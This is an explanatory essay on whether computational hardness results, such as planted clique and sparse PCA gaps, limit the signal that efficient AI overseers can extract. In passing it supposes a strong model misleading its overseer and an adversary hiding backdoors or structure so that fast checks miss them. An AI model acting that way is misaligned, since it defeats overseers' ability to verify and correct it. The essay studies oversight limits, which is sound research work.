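# Do computational hardness results limit how much signal efficient AI oversight can extract?

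## What does it mean for an overseer to extract signal?

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision, and want methods that stay reliable after models pass human level.

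Theoretical computer science gives one reason to doubt that such methods always exist. For some problems, the data determine the answer, but no known fast method finds it. For example, an encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, but nobody without the private key can recover it in a reasonable time. If supervising a strong AI system is sometimes like this, an overseer could have all the evidence it needs for a correct verdict and still be unable to reach one. Whether hardness results show that this can happen depends on what the overseer observes and what it has to decide.

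### A reviewer and a very long document

A reviewer may have to judge a long piece of work by a more able system. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary prose, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and people find it almost unreadable.

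The reviewers needed about a day to check the proof. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they had to establish that the Lean version of the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Machines did most of the rest. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and a second, written independently, accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80. The reviewers therefore extracted a reliable verdict on whether the theorem is true from a document that gave them almost no insight into why.

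Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The reviewer wants to know whether the code does what the user intended and whether it is safe to run. Lean can check a proof, but no similar checker exists for either of these questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that its volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code exceeds what an expert could understand. But volume is a different problem from computational hardness. Twice as much code of the same kind needs roughly twice as many reviewers, whereas a modest increase in the size of a computationally hard problem can make it unsolvable for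 any number of reviewers one could hire.

Weak-to-strong training is a form of scalable oversight in the broad sense of the term. Burns and colleagues had a small model, the weak supervisor, label examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. They hoped the labels would elicit abilities the strong model already had. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, but did worse than it did when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues reserve the term "scalable oversight" for methods that improve the supervisor's own judgment, and contrast their approach with it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats weak-to-strong supervision as a proxy for scalable oversight, with the weak model standing in for humans. The broader usage suits a question about computation, because under either approach a limited supervisor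 must reach good verdicts from imperfect observations. Most of this work is still research, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### The ideal overseer and the efficient one

*Signal* is the information in an overseer's observations that bears on the question it must judge. An *ideal overseer* has unlimited computation and draws the best possible inference from its observations. It still knows only what those observations reveal, so it fails if the labels it receives are random.

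An *efficient overseer* receives the same observations but must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. A method that takes n³ steps is polynomial, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, the first finishes in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. Doubling n multiplies the first method's number of steps by eight and squares the second's.

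Polynomial time includes methods that take n⁵⁰ steps, which is far more computation than any human reviewer can do. So if a hardness result shows that every polynomial-time overseer fails on large problems, people fail on them too. But hardness results of this kind don't cover the many problems that polynomial-time methods can solve only with an impractical amount of computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that finer distinctions, such as whether running time is quadratic, cubic or a higher power, probably matter for machine learning too.

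Hardness also comes in two kinds, and the difference matters for oversight. Scott Aaronson gives an example of the first in *Theory and AI Alignment*, where he notes that deciding whether any input makes a given neural network output 1 is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has ever found one. This is a *worst-case* result, meaning it concerns methods that must succeed on every network, including networks deliberately built to be hard to analyze. It doesn't rule out a fast method that succeeds on every network a company will ever train.

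*Average-case* hardness is the stronger property. It means that fast methods fail on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution, so whether a problem is hard in this sense depends on the distribution. For example, a large whole number chosen at random is even half the time, which immediately gives 2 as a factor, but no known method for ordinary computers can factor the product of two random 300-digit primes in any reasonable time. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a cipher that resisted attack only for a few keys would be useless. The statistical examples need it too, such as planted clique, the task of finding a hidden, fully connected group in an otherwise random network. Anyone arguing that oversight is hard in practice therefore has to specify which distribution the overseer's cases come from.

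### Measuring what a bounded observer can use

Claude Shannon's classical information theory assumes an ideal overseer with unlimited computing power. It assigns an encrypted message and its plain text the same information about the sender's plans. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replaced Shannon's measure with one that depends on the observer's computational limits.

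Let X be what the observer sees, Y the thing it must predict, and 𝒱 the set of prediction rules at its disposal. A rule f takes an observation x and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. Given no observation, written ∅, it returns a fixed guess. The cost of a prediction is −log f[x](y), which is zero when the rule gave the true answer y a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The best average cost within the set is

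$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

with H_𝒱(Y | ∅) defined the same way for an observer who sees nothing. *Predictive 𝒱-information* is the saving that the observation brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose half of all submitted programs are unsafe. A reviewer who cannot see the code can do no better than assign each verdict a 50% probability, for an average log loss (base 2) of one bit. If the reviewer's best available rule assigns 90% probability to one verdict on each program, and that verdict is right 90% of the time, the average loss falls to about 0.47 bits, so the code carries about 0.53 bits of usable information about its safety. If no available rule does better than 50–50 guessing, the code carries no usable information, regardless of what it contains.

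When 𝒱 includes every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, which is the signal available to the ideal overseer. Restricting 𝒱 to rules that run in polynomial time gives the signal available to the efficient overseer. For a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, the difference is the signal that the efficient overseer misses because its computation is limited.

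Two features of the definition matter for oversight. The first is that computation can create usable information. In Shannon's theory, processing data never increases the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues show that this fails for 𝒱-information. An observer whose rules only handle ordinary language gets almost no usable information from a message encrypted with RSA, but gets a good deal once the message is decrypted. An overseer might therefore gain signal when someone else computes on its behalf.

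The other feature is a problem because the formula takes the best rule in the set without counting the computation needed to find it. A decryption program with the private key built in runs quickly, so for one fixed key it belongs to the polynomial-time set, and the measure would count the ciphertext as readable. We can fix this by drawing a new secret for each problem and letting X stand for everything the overseer observes, including any examples from which it must learn. The time limit on rules in 𝒱 then covers the search as well.

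### An example: noise with a short explanation

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the two overseers can differ. It is a fast, deterministic procedure G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one, for example 128 bits into a million. G counts as a pseudorandom generator if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of the seed length. An equivalent condition, which Finzi and colleagues credit to Andrew Yao's 1982 work, is that no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

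The overseer sees the output so far and tries to predict the next bit. The ideal overseer runs G on all 2¹²⁸ seeds, discards those that don't match the output so far, and uses the rest to predict the next bit. It will nearly always be right. All the randomness in the million bits came from the seed, so together they hold at most 128 bits of uncertainty, or about 0.0001 bits each on average once the earlier ones are known. The ideal overseer's signal is therefore close to one bit, while the efficient overseer's is close to zero. Trying every seed at a billion billion per second would take around ten trillion years.

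Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this for the output as a whole. The Shannon entropy of an n-bit output is only the length of the seed. But its entropy for a polynomial-time observer is at least n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage, so the output looks almost perfectly random to that observer.

Their broader proposal, *epiplexity*, separates two things a bounded observer might find in data. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

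$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The first term, at the minimum, is the epiplexity: the structure the observer can learn. The second is what remains as noise. For the generator's output, nearly everything lands in the second term and the epiplexity is close to a constant. An efficient overseer looking at such data would get no hint that it was missing anything, because the output passes every fast test that true noise passes. Epiplexity does not say whether the structure an observer learns bears on any particular question, so 𝒱-information is the better yardstick for an overseer with a verdict to give. But it does make plain that "there is nothing to learn here" can be a fact about the observer.

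This example assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Engineers still rely on pseudorandom generators. For example, the numerical library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

The only hard part is finding the seed. Anyone who is given it can run G, compare the output with the million bits, and immediately predict the rest. The Riemann proof was likewise very hard to find but took only minutes to check.

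### Labels, interaction, weights

An overseer can get its observations in at least three ways, and hardness would enter each at a different point.

When an overseer learns from labels, it sees a weak supervisor's judgments, some of them wrong, on a set of examples and must infer the right verdict on new cases. An ideal overseer could try every candidate rule and keep the one that best explains the labels, allowing for the supervisor's mistakes. In practice, a training algorithm searches for that rule, and it may not find it even when the labels contain enough information to identify it.

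An overseer that can question a strong model can use that model's computing power. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, which they could question freely but could not inspect or retrain. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. A strong model could in principle give the overseer the equivalent of the seed, but it could also mislead the overseer. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as a trusted verifier with limited computation facing a more powerful prover that it cannot trust. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, is the best-known proposal for overseeing such a prover.

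The third route is to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Aaronson asks what one can learn from the weights in polynomial time that one couldn't learn by querying the model as a black box. He expects that, in the worst case, cryptography could hide some facts about the model's behaviour. An ideal overseer with the weights could work out the model's response to every possible input, so if an efficient overseer cannot answer a question about those responses, the only obstacle is computation.

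UK AISI has funded research on questions of this sort through the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. According to *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. In its research agenda, the fund asks complexity theorists for "formal guarantees and impossibility results" about oversight protocols. One open problem is to find tasks that people would want an AI system to do but for which a verifier provably cannot guarantee safety by questioning a prover.

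Both kinds of theorem apply only to precisely stated claims. In his talk at the Institute's alignment workshop, Aaronson points out that the classic results on weak verifiers and powerful provers all presuppose a mathematical formalisation of the claim, and he wonders whether formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" is most of the problem. The reviewers of the Riemann proof could take their statement from Mathlib, but nobody has yet written a formal statement of what it means for a million lines of code to do what the user wants.

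## Where do fast algorithms fall short of what the data allow?

Many problems in statistics can be stated exactly, unlike "is this code safe?" In a *planted problem*, someone hides a structure in otherwise random data, and the solver has to detect it or find it. Because researchers choose the distribution, they can calculate the *information-theoretic threshold*, the signal strength below which no procedure can succeed, however long it runs. The *computational threshold* is the signal strength below which no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The range between the two is a *statistical-computational gap*, where an overseer with unlimited computing power would get the answer but, as far as anyone knows, an efficient one would not.

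*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports such gaps in network analysis, tensor decomposition and robust estimation, among other areas. The standard example, planted clique, has little practical use of its own, as Wein (2025) concedes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, but it is simple enough to work through in full.

### A clique among a million vertices

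A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair has an edge. To make an instance of the planted clique problem, take n vertices and flip a fair coin for each pair, adding an edge on heads. Then pick k vertices at random and add every missing edge between them. The solver is given the graph and k, and has to find the k chosen vertices.

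Coin flips produce some cliques without any help, and a planted clique has to be larger than those to be identifiable. A given set of k vertices forms a clique by chance with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2), so the expected number of chance cliques of size k is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

For large n, the expected number of chance cliques of size k drops from enormous to negligible near k = 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 when n = 1,000,000. (The formula is a little high at this n. The expected number is about 130 at k = 33 and less than 0.001 at k = 34.) A planted clique somewhat larger than this threshold is the only one of its size, so a search through all sets of k vertices will find it. Well below the threshold, chance cliques of the same size far outnumber the planted one, and researchers have proved that nobody can reliably tell whether a graph contains a planted clique. Wein knows of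 no equivalent proof for identifying the clique's members, though he expects the same threshold to hold.

Exhaustive search is impractically slow. A graph with a million vertices contains about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 vertices. A better search builds sets one vertex at a time and abandons a set as soon as two of its members lack an edge, but it still passes through about 10⁴⁷ smaller cliques. Checking a billion billion of these per second would take more than 10²¹ years. However, anyone given the right 40 vertices can confirm that they form a clique by looking up 780 edges.

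The simplest fast method is to count each vertex's neighbours. In a random graph on a million vertices, a vertex has 500,000 neighbours on average, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 more, but about 160,000 ordinary vertices have at least that many extra neighbours by chance, so the clique's members don't stand out. The method works once the clique size k is a large enough multiple of √(n log n), which here means several thousand.

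### How the spectral algorithm finds it

A spectral method does better because it uses all the edges at once. Write the graph as a matrix A, with +1 for each pair that has an edge, −1 for each pair that doesn't, and 0 on the diagonal. Now give every vertex i a number xᵢ, with the squares of all the numbers adding up to 1, and compute the score

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,x_i x_j .$$

The highest possible score is the largest eigenvalue of A, and the numbers that achieve it form the leading eigenvector. Standard software computes both quickly. Spreading the weight evenly over a clique of size k gives a score of k − 1. In a purely random graph the highest score is about 2√n, or 2,000 for a million vertices. A clique starts to raise the largest eigenvalue once k passes √n, or 1,000, even though its own score is then only half the random maximum, because the best assignment can combine the clique with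 favourable noise. Above that size, the largest eigenvalue is about k + n/k, so a clique of 1,500 gives about 2,167.

This is why the computational threshold lies near √n, or about 1,000 vertices. Besides detecting that a clique exists, an algorithm must identify its members. *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph* (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, 1998) gave the first spectral algorithm proven to do this. It uses a matrix with 0 in place of −1. The leading eigenvector of this matrix mostly reflects that every vertex has about n/2 neighbours, and the clique appears in the second eigenvector. The algorithm shortlists the k vertices whose entries in the second eigenvector are largest in absolute value. It then outputs every vertex in the graph that has edges to at least three quarters of the shortlist.

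Alon and colleagues' proof covers cliques of at least 10√n vertices, or 10,000 in the example. The second eigenvalue is then about 5,000 and the later ones are at most about 1,000, so noise cannot distort the second eigenvector much. At least five sixths of the shortlist therefore belongs to the clique, and each clique member has edges to at least about 8,333 of the 10,000 shortlisted vertices. An outsider has edges to about half the clique, or 5,000 vertices, and to at most the 1,667 or so shortlisted vertices outside the clique, for a total of at most about 6,667. The cut-off of 7,500 separates the two groups.

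### Paying for smaller cliques with time

To find smaller cliques this way, the solver can guess two members of the clique and keep only the vertices connected to both. That leaves the rest of the clique but only a quarter of the other vertices. The square root of the number of vertices is then half what it was, so the solver can find a clique half as large. Two random vertices both fall in a clique of size √n with probability 1/n, so it takes about n guesses to pick two members. Halving the minimum clique size therefore multiplies the running time by about n.

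Repeating this a fixed number of times keeps the running time polynomial, so polynomial-time algorithms can reach any fixed fraction of √n. Researchers have also improved the starting point. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Finding Hidden Cliques of Size $\sqrt{N/e}$ in Nearly Linear Time*, reached 0.607√n in time nearly proportional to the size of the input. That constant probably has no deeper meaning, though they later wondered whether it did. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, reach 0.332√n in the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. Many researchers suspect that this time could also be nearly proportional to the size of the input.

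Their method counts small patterns in the graph. For each placement of a pattern, it multiplies the +1s and −1s along the pattern's edges, and then it adds up the results. In a random graph these products tend to cancel, whereas inside a clique they are all +1. Using only tree-shaped patterns gives the same threshold as Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm, and richer patterns pick up smaller cliques. The best known trade-offs for randomised algorithms are:

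| Smallest clique, as a multiple of √n | Vertices when n = 1,000,000 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 607 | n^2.00 |
| 0.332 | 332 | n^2.37 |
| 0.215 | 215 | n^2.79 |
| 0.152 | 152 | n^3.25 |
| 0.107 | 107 | n^3.72 |
| 0.076 | 76 | n^4.20 |

The guarantees are asymptotic in n, so the vertex counts are only a rough guide, but they show that nothing abrupt happens at 1,000 vertices. The gap concerns how running time grows with n. The usual conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm works when k is at most n^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. Getting from √n to the logarithmic threshold by repeated halving takes more steps as n grows, which brings the total running time to n raised to a multiple of log n, much like exhaustive search.

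Deep inside the gap, an efficient overseer can extract very little signal. For example, in a graph with a trillion vertices, the information-theoretic threshold for detecting a planted clique is about 80 vertices. If the clique has 10,000, an ideal overseer would almost never confuse the graph with a purely random one. A fast test can count edges, since the planted graph has slightly more, but it is right only about 50.0014% of the time when the two kinds of graph are equally likely. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025) prove in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* that, if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time test has a noticeably larger advantage over guessing than edge counting does once the number of vertices is large. By Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, the ideal overseer gets almost one bit and the edge counter gets about a billionth of a bit.

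Someone who wants to hide the clique can remove even that trace. Under the same conjecture, Nagda and Raghavendra construct a fast procedure that generates graphs with equally large cliques, on which every efficient test's advantage shrinks faster than any chosen power of 1/n. An overseer could therefore face harder cases than a random planting.

### Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the direction in which a data set varies most. In *sparse PCA* that direction involves only a few of the measured variables, as when a handful of genes out of thousands vary together. In the Wigner form of the problem, the solver sees a matrix

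$$Y=\lambda\,uu^{\top}+W,$$

where W is a symmetric n × n matrix of Gaussian noise with variance 1 and λ is the signal strength. The hidden vector u has s nonzero entries, each equal to 1/√s or −1/√s. The number s is called the sparsity.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, when the sparsity s is well below √n, a solver with unlimited time can detect the signal once its strength λ exceeds about √s, while all known fast methods need λ to be about s. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* with s = n^0.4 and λ = n^0.3. For n = 10¹⁰, the sparsity is 10,000 and the strength is 1,000, which is between the thresholds of 100 and 10,000. Ordinary PCA, which doesn't use the sparsity, would need a strength of about 100,000.

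The signal shifts 100 million entries of the matrix by 0.1 each, up or down, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fast method called diagonal thresholding looks for unusually large entries on the diagonal, but a shift of 0.1 is too small to detect there. The method needs shifts of around 1, which means λ ≈ s. A solver that guessed the right 10,000 variables and their signs could add up all 100 million shifts, for a total about 700 standard deviations above zero. There are around 10⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ wrong guesses, and the highest total among them is only about 560 standard deviations. Trying every guess would therefore identify the right one, but there are too many to try.

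Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, found a family of algorithms between these extremes. Instead of guessing all s variables, they search for a smaller set of m. If all m guesses are right, the signs included, the shifts add up to λm²/s. The noise in one such sum is about m, but the luckiest of the roughly nᵐ guesses reaches about m^(3/2), again ignoring logarithms. The right guess therefore stands out when

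$$m \gtrsim (s/\lambda)^2 .$$

Once the solver has found these m variables, it can use them to identify the others. At λ = s, a single variable is enough, and the method reduces to diagonal thresholding. At λ = √s, the solver has to guess all s variables. In the example, m is about 100, which leaves around 10⁸⁷² candidates, far fewer than 10⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to search. These algorithms are *subexponential*, meaning that their running time is about exp(n^δ) for some δ between 0 and 1, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. Ding and colleagues also give evidence that no algorithm achieves a substantially better trade-off.

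### Tensors and communities

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. In *tensor PCA* the hidden signal is a list v of n signs, each +1 or −1. The solver is given a tensor of order r whose entries are each λ times a product of r of these signs, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems, explains that recovery is possible in principle when λ is about n^(−(r−1)/2), whereas polynomial-time methods need about n^(−r/4). The two thresholds are the same for matrices, but not for higher orders. With r = 4 and n = 10,000, they are about one in a million and one in ten thousand. A natural fast method rearranges the order-4 tensor into a matrix with 100 million rows and computes its leading eigenvector. This ignores that the eigenvector's 100 million entries should all come from just 10,000 signs.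 *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, 2019) proposed a series of increasingly large matrices that recover some of the lost signal. Using the matrix at level ℓ takes time n^O(ℓ), meaning n to a power proportional to ℓ. *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices* (Kothari and Xu, 2025) proved that the required λ is proportional to n^(−r/4) ℓ^(1/2−r/4) at that level. At order 4, making ℓ four times larger halves the required λ. Earlier bounds contained an extra factor of √(log n), so they left unproved whether a solver gains anything from running longer within polynomial time.

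*Community detection* is the task of recovering hidden groups of vertices in a network from its edges alone. In the usual model, the stochastic block model, two vertices in the same group have an edge with one probability and two vertices in different groups with another. *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (Kireeva and Bandeira, 2025) describes an icebreaker at ETH Zurich in which each student got a list of "neighbours" and the class had to reconstruct the groups. The problem has a sharp computational threshold, the Kesten–Stigum bound. If the contrast between the two probabilities is above this bound, a polynomial-time algorithm does better than chance. Just below it, Wein reports, the best running time is thought to jump straight to nearly exponential, about exp(n^(1−o(1))), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero. Moderately more computing would therefore not be enough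 for a solver just short of the threshold, although it could be in planted clique or tensor PCA. With many groups, exhaustive search still works over some range below the bound.

### Detecting, finding, ruling out and optimising

"Solving" a planted problem can mean several things, and they can differ in difficulty. For cliques of size k, the main tasks are:

- *Detection*: decide whether a graph is purely random or contains a planted clique.
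- *Recovery*: given a graph with a planted clique, name its members.
- *Refutation*: given a purely random graph, prove that it contains no clique of size k. The algorithm may answer "maybe", but it must never answer "no" when a clique exists, and it must answer "no" on nearly all random graphs.
- *Optimisation*: given a purely random graph, find as large a clique as possible.

An algorithm for recovery also solves detection, because we can run it on the graph and check whether the vertices it returns form a clique. If they do, the graph is almost certainly a planted one, since a random graph almost never has a clique that large. An algorithm for refutation solves detection too, since it must answer "maybe" on a graph with a planted clique and will nearly always answer "no" on a random one. So if detection is hard, recovery and refutation are also hard. Detection can be easy even when recovery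 is hard. For example, if the planted group is merely denser than the rest of the graph, the total number of edges may reveal that the group exists without helping to identify its members.

A fast algorithm for recovering a planted structure does not generally imply one for refutation, which means proving that a random instance contains no such structure, and the reverse implication does not generally hold either. In planted clique, both become feasible when the clique size is near √n. The largest eigenvalue gives a quick refutation, because a clique of size k would make it at least k − 1. On a typical random graph with a million vertices, this proves that no clique has more than about 2,000 members, although the largest actually has about 33. In other problems the thresholds differ. One example is a network with a planted colouring, where each vertex has d neighbours, all coloured differently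 from it, and there are q colours in total. For large q, detecting the colouring and partly recovering it become easy when d exceeds q², according to Wein, but proving that a random network has no such colouring becomes easy only when d exceeds 4q².

Unlike the other tasks, optimisation concerns cliques small enough to occur by chance, and it has no known formal link to those tasks. A greedy algorithm starts with one vertex and keeps adding any vertex connected to all those chosen so far. Each addition halves the number of remaining candidates, so in a graph with a million vertices the algorithm stops at about 20. As the graph grows, the size of the clique it finds approaches half that of the largest clique. Richard Karp asked in 1976 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could do substantially better, and nobody has found one that does.

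An overseer's tasks differ in similar ways. Deciding whether a program contains a deliberate backdoor is like detection, locating the backdoor is like recovery, and certifying that there is none is like refutation. So even if certification is proven hard, an overseer might still be able to catch most backdoors. Using a recovery algorithm for detection also requires checking its answer, which is easy for a clique but may not be for a suspicious piece of code.

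### More samples in a fixed dimension

All of these gaps arise in high-dimensional problems, where the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data. Wein observes that gaps tend not to occur in classical statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed as the number of samples grows.

Sparse PCA shows why in another common form, where the solver receives N independent samples of n variables and the variance along the hidden direction is 1 + β instead of 1. The effective signal strength is β√(N/n), and ordinary PCA works once this exceeds 1, which happens when N is greater than n/β². With 100 variables and β = 0.1, that takes more than 10,000 samples. If n and β stay fixed, enough samples will push the signal past the computational threshold, and the number of sets that an exhaustive search must try stays the same. But if N only grows in proportion to n, the effective strength doesn't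 improve, while the number of candidate sets grows rapidly.

More labels would therefore help an overseer escape this kind of gap only if the number of labels grows faster than the number of things the overseer must learn about the system it judges.

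## How good is the evidence that these gaps are real?

The gaps in planted clique, sparse PCA, tensor PCA and community detection are conjectured. For planted clique, mathematicians have proved that no procedure reliably detects a clique well below 2 log₂ n vertices, that exhaustive search succeeds above that size, and that fast algorithms succeed from about √n. Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm fails between those two sizes.

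A proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Checking a clique is easy, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find every planted clique that exhaustive search can find, and there would be no gap.

Wein writes that researchers currently have no tools for deriving the hardness of statistical problems such as planted clique from P ≠ NP, so even someone certain that P ≠ NP needs separate evidence for a gap. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be rare. For example, finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, yet the spectral algorithm finds nearly every planted clique of size 10√n.

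Researchers get that evidence either by showing that one problem's hardness would imply another's or by proving that a particular class of algorithms fails. The second kind of proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but it is evidence about all fast algorithms only if the class includes algorithms as good as the best fast ones.

### Reductions from planted clique

A reduction is a fast procedure that turns instances of one problem into instances of another. Suppose it turns graphs with a planted clique into sparse PCA data with a hidden direction, and purely random graphs into pure noise. Anyone with a fast test for sparse PCA could then use it to detect cliques, so if planted clique is hard, sparse PCA is hard too. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet brought this method to statistics in 2013, and others have since applied it to many more problems. Wein calls planted-clique hardness perhaps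 the "gold standard" of the field, because people then need to believe only one conjecture.

These reductions are hard to build because their output needs the right distribution as well as the right answer. A 4-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each on four true-or-false variables. A textbook exercise converts any such formula into an equivalent 3-SAT formula, which has three variables per condition, but the result doesn't look like a random 3-SAT formula. Hsieh and colleagues point out that, despite much effort, nobody has reduced refuting random 4-SAT formulas to refuting random 3-SAT formulas.

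Reductions from planted clique have mostly reached problems with a similar structure, and they have not yet reproduced sharp thresholds. Their conclusions also depend on planted clique being hard. A fast algorithm for it would not solve the other problems, but it would remove this reason for thinking them hard. Some reductions start instead from lattice problems, such as finding a short vector in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already assume these problems are hard in the worst case, and for certain statistical problems that assumption implies average-case hardness.

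### Algorithms that see only averages

A *statistical query algorithm* chooses a function and receives its average over the data, with a small error that an adversary may choose. For example, an algorithm looking for genes that vary together could ask for the average product of gene 3 and gene 7. It never sees individual examples, but it can compute for as long as it likes between queries. To prove a lower bound, researchers show that any one query can distinguish only a tiny share of the possible hidden signals from pure noise. For the rest, the adversary can return the answer expected under pure noise. The algorithm then needs either an enormous number of queries or more accurate answers than the samples can support.

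People often cite these bounds as evidence that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, fails. Wein cautions that the bounds do not rigorously prove this, although the standard analysis of gradient descent fits the model.

The statistical query model also makes some wrong predictions. It applies only to independent samples, so it can't handle planted clique directly, although a two-sided version of the problem gives the expected threshold near √n. It overstates the difficulty of tensor PCA, where statistical query algorithms do worse than known polynomial-time methods. Because it allows unlimited computation between queries, it also makes some problems easy that researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

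### Sum-of-squares proofs

The *sum-of-squares* method attempts refutation, which here means proving that a graph has no clique of size k. It gives each vertex i an unknown xᵢ that is 1 if the vertex belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. The unknowns must add up to k, and xᵢxⱼ must be 0 whenever no edge joins i and j. The method looks for an algebraic derivation from these equations that some sum of squares equals −1. Squares are never negative, so such a derivation proves that no clique of size k exists. Limiting the derivation to polynomials of degree at most d keeps the running time to about n^O(d), where n is the number of vertices.

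The eigenvalue refutation of cliques larger than about 2√n is a degree-2 sum-of-squares derivation. Higher degrees allow many more arguments, and some researchers have proposed sum of squares as the best general-purpose algorithm for a wide range of problems. But in 2016 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that it fails on planted clique when the clique size k is well below √n. A typical random graph has no clique of that size, but no fixed-degree derivation can prove it.

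This evidence is limited because refutation can be harder than detection. However, Barak and colleagues' proof for planted clique also contained a calculation about detection, which researchers turned into a separate method.

### Polynomials of low degree

The *low-degree method* treats polynomials in the data as tests. Counting the edges of a graph is a polynomial of degree 1, since it adds up one variable per edge. Counting triangles has degree 3, since each triangle is a product of three edge variables. Let P be the planted distribution and Q the null distribution, which is pure noise. The *advantage* at degree D is

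$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb E_{P}f-\mathbb E_{Q}f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{Q}f}},$$

the largest shift in average that planting causes in any polynomial of degree at most D, measured in standard deviations under noise. If the advantage stays bounded as n grows, no such polynomial separates the two distributions cleanly.

One can often calculate this by hand. For planted clique, take the products of +1s and −1s along a pattern's edges that Kunisky and Mao's algorithm adds up. In a random graph, each product averages zero. If each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, then in a planted graph a pattern with v vertices averages (k/n)^v, the probability that all its vertices belong to the clique. The squared advantage is the sum of the squares of these averages:

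$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}^2=\sum_{\text{patterns with 1 to } D \text{ edges}}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v}.$$

A pattern with v vertices can appear on about nᵛ/v! sets of vertices, so its total contribution is proportional to (k²/n)^v. This is small when k is below the computational threshold of about √n and large when k is above it. In a graph with a million vertices, single edges (v = 2) contribute 0.00005 for a clique of 100 vertices and 5,000 for a clique of 10,000.

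The same sum also includes the ideal overseer's extra information. Each larger pattern contributes less, but there are far more of them, and for a clique of 100 the total passes 1 once D reaches roughly 80. In general, the total passes 1 at a degree of around (log n)². Wein's survey gives the corresponding theorem that, for k = n^a with a below 1/2, no polynomial of degree much below (log n / log log n)² detects the clique, even weakly.

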